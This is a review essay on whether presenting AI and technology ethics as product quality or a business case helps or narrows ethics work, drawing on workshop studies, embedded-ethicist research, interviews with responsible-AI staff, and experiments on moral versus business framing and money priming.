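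The evidence comes from messages and check-ins that the facilitators did not collect systematically, after some of the workshops. Teams that cared more about ethics may also have been more willing to change their plans, and might have kept up their attention to ethics without the written objectives. Even so, people are plausibly more likely to do work that appears in their plan.

Writing an ethical commitment as an objective may also change its content. Lange and colleagues warn that this "risks domesticating ethical commitments into manageable deliverables". A commitment to reduce an error rate can go into planning documents unchanged, but a doubt about the product's purpose would first have to become a task, such as a user study, and the team could complete the study and carry on as planned. If the commitments that survive are mostly those that fit the planning documents, their survival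 is a poor measure of whether a workshop changed anything important.

The most detailed account of a team's commitments involved a product team that was making a large change to its technology. The participants found the planned exercises rigid, so the facilitators dropped the agenda and asked which technical challenge worried them most. This brought out a conflict the team had been avoiding, between scaling the system and keeping it fair. The team committed to revised Responsibility Objectives for its next development cycle. The workshop got people to face a real ethical problem, but one with how the system worked, like the accuracy gap in the mood feature.

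In the last of the five episodes, a corporate restructuring changed a project's scope shortly after a workshop with the team, which was developing a feature for business customers. The Responsibility Objectives no longer described the project, and the team eventually shelved them. But the facilitators had also encouraged the team to make a presentation for the whole company and an internal website for discussion. The presentation interested neighbouring teams, and discussion about the ethics of that kind of product continued on the website.

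Lange and colleagues take this as a sign that the workshop's effects were resilient. It also shows a limit of putting ethics into the plan, since the commitments could last only as long as the plan did and did not constrain the people who changed it. The website did not depend on the project's scope and could have hosted a debate about whether Google should make such products at all, but nobody had to act on what people wrote there.

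A plan can also start from the practitioner's own problem. *Building an Ethics-Focused Action Plan* (Gray, Obi and colleagues, 2024) reports on six three-hour online workshops for 26 people, half practitioners and half students with some industry experience. Participants identified ethical dilemmas they had faced at work and built action plans from pieces of existing ethics methods. This format leaves more room for doubts about a product's purpose because it doesn't start from the product's objectives. However, a team doesn't have to give time or budget to a plan made outside it.

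### Whether any team changed course

Neither of the two papers on the Google workshops reports that a team dropped or redirected a project because of a workshop. The only change of scope they describe, in the episode about business customers, resulted from the restructuring.

In their 2023 paper, Lange and colleagues made the conceptual case for the method and said they were studying its effectiveness in other work. In 2026, Lange and colleagues still had no formal evaluation of outcomes and no systematic data on whether teams carried out their Responsibility Objectives. They acknowledge that they can't rule out self-serving bias in the facilitators' judgements. Google's own account of the pilot, *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, counts 248 employees from 23 teams and describes the result as deeper, continuing consultations on AI ethics in product development. More consultation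 could lead to a change of direction, but does not by itself show that one occurred.

The weight we can give to the absence of redirected projects depends on how likely the paper was to report one. If 1 workshop in 20 led a team to drop or redirect its project, 70 independent workshops would produce three or four such cases on average, and the chance of none would be 0.95 to the power of 70, or about 3%. If each case had only a one in four chance of appearing in the paper, because the facilitators did not always follow up or Google kept it confidential, the chance of reading about none would rise to about 41%. But if 1 workshop in 5 had this effect, that chance would fall back to about 3%, even with the same odds of publication.

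On these made-up odds, the lack of reported examples is evidence against the workshops often redirecting projects, but only weak evidence about whether they occasionally do. The odds of publication may have been even lower, because the paper is mainly about failures. But Lange and colleagues discuss co-optation at length, and citing one abandoned project would have been the natural way to answer that concern.

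The evidence also comes from one company with its own engineering culture, and Google makes the business case for ethics well beyond these workshops. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) called the company's principled approach to AI practical because it can save engineers from retrofitting a product after launch, and said the approach fitted Google's commitment to "product excellence". Teams that hear this from the company may judge ethics by its usefulness, whatever a facilitator tells them.

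Lange and colleagues consider team-level trust necessary but not sufficient for responsible innovation. They say that conflicts between commercial pressures and social values need forms of governance that workshops cannot provide.

### Outside researchers in laboratories

Google's facilitators work for the company whose products they discuss, whereas Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) relies on someone from outside the team. A social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory, usually for about 12 weeks, and meets individual researchers regularly to talk through decisions they are making. For each decision, they discuss the opportunity it presents, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the likely outcomes. These discussions are meant to help researchers notice social and ethical considerations that already influence their work, and then take them into account deliberately.

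In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) describes two such studies he carried out at universities in Delft, the Netherlands, and Tempe, Arizona. He worked closely with four doctoral students in molecular biology and, for comparison, interviewed four others only at the beginning and end. The clearest change in practice concerned safety. At a laboratory meeting, he mentioned that people who wore gloves to protect themselves from a toxic chemical would then open cupboards with the same gloves on. An argument about safety rules followed, and a few days later several members of the group had started wearing lab coats again. Workload prompted a change of direction of a sort for one student, who saw a chart of his research and realised he had taken on too much and needed to drop some lines of work.

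Schuurbiers also asked the students what their research was for. They told him that scientists should be free from demands for social relevance, because nobody can predict which research will prove useful. He pointed out that private organisations with practical aims paid for most of their projects, and asked how a funder should choose between proposals if usefulness was unpredictable. The students came to accept that funders needed some test of relevance. Schuurbiers values these conversations more for the reflection itself than for any directly observable change in practice.

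His studies offer some support for starting with usefulness. The students seemed willing to discuss the larger questions only if they found that the conversations also helped them with their own work. But he was a guest, and he notes that an embedded ethicist can't let criticism spoil good relations with the hosts and has no authority if they strongly disagree.

Recent work with the method shows a similar pattern. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) follows four early-career scientists on a large German project. One at first saw public engagement as time lost from the laboratory, but later planned to take part in an open day. Another looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and a third started to redistribute project money within the research group. None of these changes altered the project's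 purpose. The current version of the method also discourages the embedded researcher from challenging that purpose. She may ask questions, including why a product is worth making, but she may not introduce values or suggestions, so she cannot argue that the product isn't worth making.

STIR is a weak test of whether reflection can change aims. It deals with the stage between funding and regulation, when the aim is usually already set, and doctoral students have little say in setting it.

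The closest comparison with Google comes from DSM, a Dutch science company. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) reports on weekly conversations with five researchers who were developing a microbe to make a chemical otherwise made from petroleum. The standard discussion guide covered technical and social considerations. Flipse and colleagues added economic ones because they judged that the guide would not work in a company without them.

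The lead geneticist wanted to present his results at a scientific conference, but the business department had refused. He thought sharing them would be good for science and that other scientists might have useful suggestions. After the conversations, he argued instead that the process was greener than a rival's and that the company needed to convince the market of this. The embedded researcher had also raised the matter with executives. Within three months, the geneticist had permission to speak.

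The business argument appears to have worked where the scientific and moral ones had not, although the researcher's conversation with the executives may have helped. The geneticist got much of what he wanted, but the purpose of the talk had changed from sharing knowledge with other scientists to persuading customers. He also said that the team had so far contributed nothing to the scientific community.

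All five researchers came to see the conversations as part of their job. Most of the changes Flipse and colleagues describe involved sustainability, the company's reputation or better ways to persuade coworkers. The project's managers saw the value for individuals but had hoped for a larger benefit to the company. Flipse and colleagues proposed to achieve this by tying social and ethical considerations to the company's key performance indicators, the measures it uses to judge its projects. They also warned that the method had to leave room for critical inquiry if it was to be more than a public relations tool.

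## Interviews with ethics staff who argue from product quality

Ethics staff have to win over the same product managers year after year, while workshop facilitators and visiting researchers see a team for a few days or weeks. Researchers have studied how ethics staff do this mostly by interviewing them.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI, the industry's usual name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns in AI products. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies that gathered evidence directly from people working in industry. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while only two studies ran controlled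 experiments. All nine reviewers had written studies that qualified for the review, and five work at Microsoft Research.

More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe small teams and short deadlines, which leave time for only a shallow check for bias. Leaders often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The studies are not a random sample of companies, and people who do ethics work may be quicker than others to notice when it is neglected. But the complaint appears in papers from 2019 through 2025, so it is hard to blame on a few badly run firms.

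Staff who want more support appeal to four motives. They can promise to make the work easier, for instance with tools that suit the way engineers already work, or point to long-term profit and reputation, to customers who want responsible AI now, or to regulation. Deng and colleagues separate the two commercial arguments because one concerns a distant return and the other an immediate sale. In two recent studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it.

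The review also repeats a warning from several studies that relying too much on profit can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise. Practitioners in many of the studies said that profit-based reasons were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real ethical change. This is close to the critics' case against product-value framing, but it is mostly informed opinion. Metcalf and colleagues' study of ethics owners, one of the sources for the warning, had no comparison group. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, so this literature could hardly have tested the claim.

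### Three ways to recast an ethical concern

In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer describe in detail how staff make their case. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the US who worked on AI ethics, or had done so in the previous three years, at eight companies. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that mainly sell to other businesses. Most were engineers or product managers. The researchers left out lawyers, policy staff and people who only did research, because they wanted to hear from those closest to the products.

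These ethics staff had little authority. One recalled belonging to a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. An applied scientist came in to reduce harms before a major launch at another company. That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but the scientist recalled being told that there were three months left and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

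Staff had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, since measuring doesn't interfere with a product launch. One team got a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing platform, which engineers use to compare versions of a product. The engineers could then see how a change affected fairness, but they did not have to act on the result.

Staff recast problems in one of three ways to get them fixed. The most effective was to present them as regulatory issues. Staff told product teams that a fix could keep the company out of an expensive lawsuit, or asked the legal department to settle the matter. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had whole teams documenting their models or working on fairness in advert delivery, because existing or expected laws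 covered those subjects.

Arguing from legal risk also frames ethics as product value when the aim is to spare the company a cost, and it narrowed the work in a similar way. A few interviewees were frustrated that their teams' goals had shifted towards compliance, leaving too few resources for explaining AI systems to users and giving users more control. One said the team was now doing the right thing for the business and for compliance, but not for the people who would use the products.

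The second recasting presented ethics as product quality. Staff at social media companies looked for fixes that would treat users more equally and keep them on the platform. One product manager gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in what creators could earn, and argued that such bias would destroy customers' trust and threaten growth. For language models, staff argued that businesses and consumers would avoid a model that made things up or produced abuse. These arguments won cooperation from product teams and gave companies a reason to keep the ethics team. That mattered because several interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs shortly before or after the interviews.

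The third was crisis response. During elections, public unrest or a scandal, product teams let ethics staff make bigger changes to a model than usual, and make them fast. The extra authority was temporary, but some of the work outlasted it. One engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content during high-risk periods led to a broader project on sensitive content. Defenders of product-value framing expect staff to build on past successes in this way, although the new project still concerned how the platform worked rather than its purpose.

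### Minimum viable ethics

Some concerns didn't fit any of these descriptions. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near future and a fix would badly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

Small groups of users lost out too, because the quality argument usually depends on how many people a problem affects. One engineer wanted to promote better local content so that people would take more part in civic life. The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main targets.

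Ahlawat and colleagues found that some ethics staff narrowed their requests and projects in anticipation of product teams' objections. Critics predict this self-censorship, and interviews are fairly good evidence of it because people know what they have stopped asking for. The study doesn't compare new staff with veterans, so we can't tell whether the habit grows with experience. It also doesn't show whether staff developed the habit because they argued from product quality or because they lacked authority.

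The quality argument could also favour a bad decision. At one company, product leaders and executives wanted to cut civic and political content across the board to entertain users better. This might well have improved many individual users' experience. An integrity team, which works on the reliability of information on a platform, objected that some of this content was good for society. Ahlawat and colleagues don't say what the company did.

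In another case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as an exciting feature to sell. It kept the feature but, as a compromise, accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system, which made the product safer.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the overall result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the industry's term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Such ethics covers what the law requires, what many users would notice and what might cause a scandal. It can do little about moral questions beyond compliance or quality. Companies usually improve a minimum viable product after releasing it, and the interviewees hoped that regulation and industry standards would help improve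 ethics too. Ahlawat and colleagues share this hope but warn that companies get to decide what compliance means when a law is vague, as they did with privacy law.

### Offering a better product

Staff may also talk about quality to avoid an awkward conversation. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had held ethics roles at several companies. She very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers because she thought they were loaded. Instead, she picked up each company's jargon and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product", which in her experience everyone could support.

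Arguing from product quality lets her avoid accusing the engineers and probably gets her into more meetings. But a team can accept her help without ever agreeing that it has an ethical problem. If the product's metrics later improve without her fix, she can't remind the team of an earlier agreement that the problem was ethical.

Staff who promise a better product may also be asked how they will measure the improvement. James, a doctoral student, interned at a large company that made its money from engagement. His team studied whether the company could make its AI products more responsible by adding friction, meaning small obstacles that slow people down. To persuade the company, the team had to show that it would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by adding friction. James didn't see any evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited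 to producing it. Without that evidence, the company went on favouring engagement.

Engineers also wanted numbers. When one ethics worker recommended software for checking fairness, the engineers asked him what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often no law or agreed standard set a score, because someone first had to decide what fairness meant for that model.

Some of the supposed conflict between ethics and quality was imaginary. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, did not find that ethical changes made models less accurate, though he kept meeting product teams who feared they would. This is a point in favour of product-value framing, because those teams needed to hear about accuracy, and a moral argument would not have removed their fear.

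Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a problem that called for leaving AI out of the feature rather than correcting the model. So working among people who talked about better products had not stopped them from thinking about direction, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim. But Ali and colleagues don't report whether any company took that advice. This kind of objection to direction also fits the language of quality best, since a feature may work better without AI.

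A consultant made the bluntest criticism of product direction, complaining that venture capital pays for products nobody needs, such as better adverts. Saying such things can be risky for employees. Dave started the ethics programme at a previous company but left because he expected to be the one who would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he had no protection if he did. He also thought that ethics workers were often too junior to carry such decisions.

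### Tactics and sincere belief

Five of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said they made a business case for ethics as a strategy for winning over product teams. Eight others sincerely equated ethics with accuracy or with giving every user a consistent experience. Many ethical problems do concern accuracy or consistency, including the accuracy gap in the mood feature, but the engineer's question does not.

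Critics suspect that people who believe the business case stop noticing what it leaves out. Ahlawat and colleagues list the interviewees behind each finding, so a reader can roughly check this. All five interviewees who used the business case as a tactic, but only four of the eight who believed in it, mentioned one of two limits: that concerns outside law and quality rarely led to action, or that work for small groups was hard to justify.

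The difference is in the direction critics would predict, but the numbers are tiny. If the nine people who mentioned a limit had been picked at random from the thirteen, they would have included all five tacticians about one time in ten. The interviewers also adapted their questions to each person, so someone who did not mention a limit may still have known about it. Half of the believers did see a limit, which suggests that sincere belief doesn't prevent everyone from seeing one.

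Belief may matter more to what staff think they are entitled to. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted power over launches, but nine of the 26 people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study saw their main contribution as giving product teams good analysis, and thought they lacked the background to make the final decision. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, since a model also had to be useful and affordable. Their deference may reflect modesty about a difficult trade-off, or years of working without authority. Either way, they are unlikely to demand a say over direction.

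### Soft resistance among designers and managers

Some researchers see the same behaviour as a form of opposition. For *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong (2021) interviewed user experience (UX) professionals at large US companies and observed professional meetups. UX professionals find out what people need from a product and design how they interact with it. Those in the study wanted to make room for their own expertise on questions of value, make values visible to colleagues, and change how the company dealt with those values. Wong calls their tactics "soft" because they are partial and often rely on the industry's own way of thinking, but argues that they can still bring about change.

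Wong's dissertation, *Values by Design Imaginaries* (2020), describes designers who subtly subvert existing practices while appearing to do business as usual. An outsider may struggle to tell this subversion from actual business as usual. One way is to see what a designer does when the business argument fails. Someone who was using the argument as cover will look for another way to press the concern, while someone who has come to rely on it will probably drop the matter. Ahlawat and colleagues, who borrow the idea of soft resistance, observe that outsiders may find such tactics feeble while coworkers regard the same people as radicals.

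Small acts of resistance may have little combined effect. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024), another study of UX professionals, recommends that they turn isolated efforts into a strategy, and accepts that larger changes may have to come from above. Better tools are also unlikely to be enough. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* criticises research on design for concentrating on tools, which do little about unequal power or the business priorities that shape technical discussions.

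Product managers have more power than designers, but they must also answer for profits. *Strategies of Product Managers* (2024), a study from Tel Aviv University, applies the idea of soft resistance to them, drawing on interviews with 20 product managers in Israel and a survey of 81. It sorts them by how much influence they think they have and how much they prioritize users. "Activists" feel influential and fight for users. "Empathetic" managers also care about users but feel they can only soften bad decisions. "Institutional" managers trust the company's procedures and leave ethics to the lawyers. "Hackers" use their influence to raise revenue, sometimes coming close to what one manager called the ethical red line.

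Hackers were the largest group in the survey, with 34 people, followed by 23 activists, 16 empathetic managers and 7 institutional ones. The types are rough because four groups fitted the answers only slightly better than three, and the managers rated their own influence. Still, an ethics employee who takes a purely moral argument to a product manager has a fair chance of meeting someone who puts revenue first.

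The activists often made the business case themselves. One said she would show executives real customer complaints and explain how charging people immediately could damage revenue later, but would never ask them to choose between $8 million and doing good.

But managers in the same study also put users first at the company's expense. One cut into the company's revenue to give users a better experience, and nobody objected, because the company saw serving users as its mission. Another, the only person in her company who understood a new set of privacy rules, chose a more transparent design that cost much more to develop. Both decisions show that people can sometimes act on a value that costs the company money, though neither was about whether the product should exist. It seems to have helped that one company already shared the value and that nobody else at the other knew enough about the rules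 to object.

The clearest challenge to management's direction in the study began when management asked for a feature that would cost each user a little and earn the company a great deal. The product manager and her colleagues started what she called a "war" against the feature because "it just felt wrong", and they discussed not releasing it, but management overruled them.

The company withdrew another feature for a different reason. The feature rounded prices up for users and payments down for the people who provided the service. The manager who invented it said the business team loved it. The company withdrew it only after the providers found out and were furious.

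### Whether newer interviews show a change

Responsible AI has become more professional since the earliest of these interviews. According to Deng and colleagues, studies published since 2023 describe more dedicated jobs, more routine fairness testing and more formal company policies than earlier ones did. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. But the newer studies still report that ethics teams are understaffed compared with the teams that build AI. Most of the 161 studies also concern older kinds of AI that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues ask for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ.

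In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision. Each person worked through three hypothetical dilemmas set in manufacturing. In one, an agent used aggressive but legal tactics. In another, an agent's shift schedule affected some groups of workers more than others.

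Most participants rarely reasoned from values such as fairness, dignity and privacy, although the researchers had expected them to. Many argued from the law, company policy or normal business practice. One software engineer thought the people who use a tool were responsible for what they did with it, and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" A product manager who usually reasoned from customers' interests made an openly ethical argument in one scenario, but only because it agreed with the long-term interests of the customers and the company.

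There were exceptions, including another product manager who reasoned mainly from ethics in 8 of the 10 parts of the exercise and said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong". Eleven people are too few to show how common either way of thinking is, and the dilemmas were hypothetical. The hypothetical setting is also useful, though, because participants had no launch to protect and no product manager to win over, so they had less need to use business reasons as a tactic. They may have felt they were speaking for their employer, but their answers suggest some practitioners think in business terms even when nobody needs persuading.

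### Which arguments actually worked

Interviews with ethics staff are a good source on what they say to product teams and what they have given up asking for, but a poor one on why product teams agree. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, 12 of the 26 interviewees had little insight into how product teams reached their decisions, or said that ethics was only one of many considerations. A team might fix a bias because an ethics employee promised happier customers, because an engineer was ashamed of it, or because the fix was already planned for the next month.

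Staff also choose their arguments to suit the concern, which makes business reasons look more persuasive than they are. Suppose that product teams agree to 7 out of 10 cheap fixes and 1 out of 10 expensive ones, whatever argument they hear. An ethics employee makes the business case for ten cheap fixes and uses moral arguments for ten expensive ones, where the business case is harder to make. Her business arguments will succeed seven times as often as her moral ones, even though her choice of argument had no effect.

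The same problem applies to the case of the team that went to "war" over the profitable feature. Their moral argument failed, but the feature promised so much money that a business argument might have failed too. Or a business argument might have been their only chance, if they could have shown that users would leave. To find out, researchers would need to present similar managers with the same concern and vary only the reason for acting on it.

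## Experiments comparing moral and business arguments

Most experiments comparing moral and business arguments concern environmental projects and workplace diversity. Research on responsible AI includes few experiments, so much of the evidence on how a business reason affects a moral one comes from other fields.

An ideal experiment would have four groups. Suppose researchers randomly divide 400 managers into groups of 100, and all of them read about the same harmful feature. In the group that hears no argument for fixing it, 30 managers approve the fix. In the group that hears a moral argument, 50 approve, and in the group that hears a business argument, 45 do. The fourth group hears both. If the two effects add up, 65 of its members will approve. A figure between 50 and 65 would be no cause for concern, because either argument alone would have persuaded some of the same managers. But if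 fewer than 50 approved, the business argument would have displaced part of the moral one.

Psychologists use the term "crowding out" for cases where an outside reason for doing something weakens a motive the person already had. A business argument for ethics could weaken moral motives in this way, which would matter most once the business reason no longer applied.

### Business arguments and investments that lose money

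Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021) came close to this test in *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices*, using three of the four groups. They recruited 210 professionals online from 19 countries, mostly from the UK. Slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing. One group heard that sustainability is good for business, another heard that companies have a responsibility to society and nature, and a control group heard no argument. Everyone then said how likely they were to approve several investments that would improve a hypothetical company's environmental record. The investments differed in cost and in how much they would benefit the company's reputation and the environment.

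The business case did not make people more willing to invest than the responsibility case did, even when an investment promised financial and reputational gains. For investments that would lose money and not improve the company's reputation, approval fell much further in the business-case group than in either of the other two groups, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability*, the researchers' own account of the study.

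This is what critics of product-value framing predict. Without the control group, the result might mean only that talk of responsibility had made people more generous. The paper's abstract mentions only the difference from the responsibility group, so that finding is probably more secure than the claim that the business case was worse than no argument.

The study was also fairly small. If the groups were equal, each had 70 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is about half a standard deviation or more. The business case did not raise people's stated motivation to act on sustainability at work, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

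Crowding out is one possible explanation, but people who have just watched a video about profit may also assume that the next question is about profit and answer accordingly. Their moral motives could be intact an hour later. The participants filled in the questionnaire straight after hearing the arguments, and none had a real budget at stake.

The researchers recommend using moral and business arguments together and being open about the trade-offs. This is sensible advice, but their experiment did not test it, because no participant heard both arguments. We therefore don't know from their results what happens when an ethics employee says that a feature is unfair and will also lose customers, which is the usual case in a technology firm.

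In *Non-monetary narratives motivate businesses to engage with climate change*, Luederitz, Animesh and colleagues (2023) studied the question outside the laboratory. They interviewed 13 Canadian small-business owners who had acted on climate change and wrote three versions of each owner's story. In one the owner wanted to make money, in another the owner cared about the community or the environment, and in the third the owner loved a challenge or felt driven to excel. For ten days in 2021, Facebook showed short summaries of these stories to Canadians whose listed interests suggested they might run a small business.

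The stories that weren't about money drew 55% more responses, but only 0.57% of viewings led to a click on a link. If Facebook showed the three versions equally often, and the 55% applies to these clicks, about 4 in 1,000 viewings of the money stories led to a click, compared with about 6 in 1,000 for the others.

The researchers could not check who owned a business, and Facebook's advertising algorithm influenced who saw which story. The winning stories also included some about personal ambition, so part of their advantage may have had nothing to do with ethics. The experiment is some evidence that business owners don't need to hear about money before they will listen, but because clicking required no sacrifice, it provides little evidence of what they would give up.

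### Moral arguments that fit the company's values

Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals*, studied employees who try to "sell" a social issue to managers, that is, to get them to spend time, money or attention on it. Earlier research had found that employees think economic language works best. Mayer and colleagues concluded from three surveys and an experiment that moral language influences managers most, especially when employees tie it to the organisation's values or mission.

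In one survey, 141 working adults described times they had raised a social issue with a superior. The issues included local charities, disaster relief, and race and gender at work. Those who used moral language did best when they also presented the issue as a good fit with the organisation's values.

Another survey covered 88 pairs of employees and managers found through an international business network. The employees reported how much they had appealed to values, made a business case or linked the issue to the company's mission. Their managers rated how persuasive they had been and reported whether the organisation had acted. According to Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, managers gave more support when moral language fitted the mission. Economic language was less effective, and so was moral language alone. Mayer thinks a moral argument with no link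 to the company's values may backfire by showing how far the issue is from the company's main business.

The employees described the arguments and the managers judged the results, so an employee who remembered herself as both principled and successful could not inflate both measures. But the employees chose their own arguments, so this survey has the same weakness as interviews with ethics staff. People may use moral language mainly for issues their managers already support.

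The experiment avoided that problem, but its result was more awkward. In it, 170 adults imagined that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee had suggested a green technology. They read arguments for the idea and rated how persuasive the employee was. Michigan Ross reports that economic framing did better than moral framing, yet Mayer and colleagues still count the experiment as support for their conclusion. Both can be right if moral language did better when it fit the company's values but economic language did better overall.

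Mayer suggests that participants may have answered as they thought a manager should, by focusing on profit. If he is right, people who play managers in experiments may be more focused on profit than real managers are. In earlier slides summarising the research, Mayer (2016) reported that the business case had no effect across five studies, and that the moral case helped only sometimes, and most when it fitted the organisation's mission.

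Mayer and colleagues also looked at why the combination worked. Managers seemed to respond because they expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, not because the argument made them more eager to help others. This counts against the idea that managers respond only to business reasons, since a manager who saw the matter purely as a business decision would have no reason to feel guilty.

The finding on fit is less encouraging for anyone who wants to question a product's direction. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a clean drinking water campaign, which would appeal more to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill. Yet the paper mill may well bear more responsibility for water pollution. If the messaging company has promised to protect its users' privacy, the engineer can remind her managers of that promise. But if its mission is to make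 communication more personal, the mood feature fits that mission better than her objection does.

Like product-value framing, moral language that fits the company's mission can tie ethics to the company's existing aims. It leaves more room for ethics, though, because a company's stated values are usually broader than its revenue targets. The issues in the first survey also differed from hers. Giving to a local charity costs a company much less than abandoning a product.

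### Executives who believe that responsibility pays

If the business case works by convincing people, those who already believe it should do more for society than those who don't. Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017), in *Ideology and the Micro-Foundations of CSR*, tested this in four studies of executives and students. CSR, or corporate social responsibility, is what companies do for society beyond their legal duties. The researchers used a prediction game to measure how strongly people believed CSR is profitable, and compared that belief with their decisions about CSR.

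People who believed that corporate social responsibility (CSR) is profitable were no more likely than others to engage in meaningful CSR, according to IESE Insight's *Social responsibility*. Hafenbrädl and Waeger explain this by what they call fair market ideology, the belief that the market economy is fair and legitimate. People who hold this belief readily accept that doing good is also profitable, but this effect is roughly offset because they feel less guilt and outrage at the harm CSR is supposed to address, and so have less reason to act.

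The same ideology produces both the belief in the business case and the weaker moral feelings. This differs from crowding out, in which the business case itself would weaken those feelings. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to believe in the business case, so their studies can't show what would happen if an ethics employee persuaded a sceptic of it.

The findings suggest that executives often already believe the business case. Stanford Social Innovation Review concludes that a case built on facts is unlikely to move them in the way advocates hope. Metcalf and colleagues found a similar faith in markets in Silicon Valley. If an ethics employee tells such people that fairness is profitable, they may readily agree but provide no budget.

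### Seeing an ethical choice as a business decision

A business argument might also change what people think they are deciding. A person in a business decision frame treats a choice as a matter of costs and benefits and doesn't consider whether it is right. A manager in this frame wouldn't have to reject a moral objection, because she wouldn't see it as relevant.

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of dilemmas in which people had to choose whether to cooperate. In the first two, people cooperated less under a weak system of monitoring and penalties than under no system at all. If penalties only made selfish behaviour less rewarding, even a weak one should have increased cooperation slightly. Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that the penalty led people to treat an ethical choice as a business one.

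Suppose, for example, that following a safety rule costs a team $10,000. There is no penalty for breaking the rule, but most teams follow it because they think they should. The company then introduces a fine of $20,000 and catches one offender in ten, so breaking the rule costs $2,000 on average. A team that now sees the rule as a business matter will break it and save $8,000. If the company caught three offenders in four, the average cost would rise to $15,000, which is enough to make the team comply even without the moral motive.

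By analogy, a weak business case might be worse than none. An ethics employee who tells a product manager that a fairness fix will keep a few hundred customers invites her to compare those customers with the cost of the fix. The analogy is loose, though, because a penalty comes from someone with power over you and may signal distrust, while the ethics employee is only giving a reason. Tenbrunsel and Messick's results make the change of frame plausible in a technology firm but don't show that a colleague's argument can cause it.

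In *Seeing green* (2013), Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues claimed that merely being reminded of money is enough to make people more likely to see decisions in business terms and to form unethical intentions. They used priming, which means exposing people to a cue, such as words or pictures related to money, and seeing whether it affects what they do next. In the first of four studies, people who had seen the money cues expressed more unethical intentions than a control group. In the second, people who had seen the cues were more likely to adopt a business decision frame.

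Research on money priming has not held up well. If the effect were reliable, it would be a problem for ethics in any company, because product teams look at revenue charts and growth targets all day, and no workshop could counteract that.

### How money priming has fared in replication

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 246 experiments, 100 of them unpublished. The overall effect was a Hedges' g of 0.31, meaning that the averages of the money-primed and control groups differed by roughly 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the money-primed group would score higher in the predicted direction than someone from the control group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

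The figure depends heavily on which experiments go into it.

| Experiments | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| Published | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Unpublished | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Preregistered | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

The 47 preregistered experiments showed no effect on average. The researchers had recorded their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis until it shows an effect.

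Publication bias is the most likely reason for much of the gap. An experiment with 30 people in each group reaches the usual threshold for significance only if the observed difference is at least about half a standard deviation. If journals mostly publish significant results, small experiments are published mainly when they find large effects, some of which are due to chance. Lodder and colleagues did find larger effects in smaller studies, except among the preregistered ones.

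Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*. They were responding to Kathleen Vohs, a leading researcher in the field, who had defended money priming by listing studies that supported it. According to Lodder and colleagues, 85% of the results in her main list were significant, though experiments with that much statistical power should have produced significant results only about 70% of the time. Eugene Caruso, who had co-written an early paper on money and support for free markets, later tested five ways of priming people with money and found that none had a consistent effect.

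The evidence against money priming has gaps too. Of the 47 preregistered experiments, 38 measured how far people defend the existing social system, which is not closely related to ethics at work. Experiments that measured behaviour found larger effects than the rest, and only one of those was preregistered. The most promising results came from 13 laboratory experiments in which people handled money, for instance by counting banknotes. Their average effect after correction for publication bias was 0.77, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.46, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

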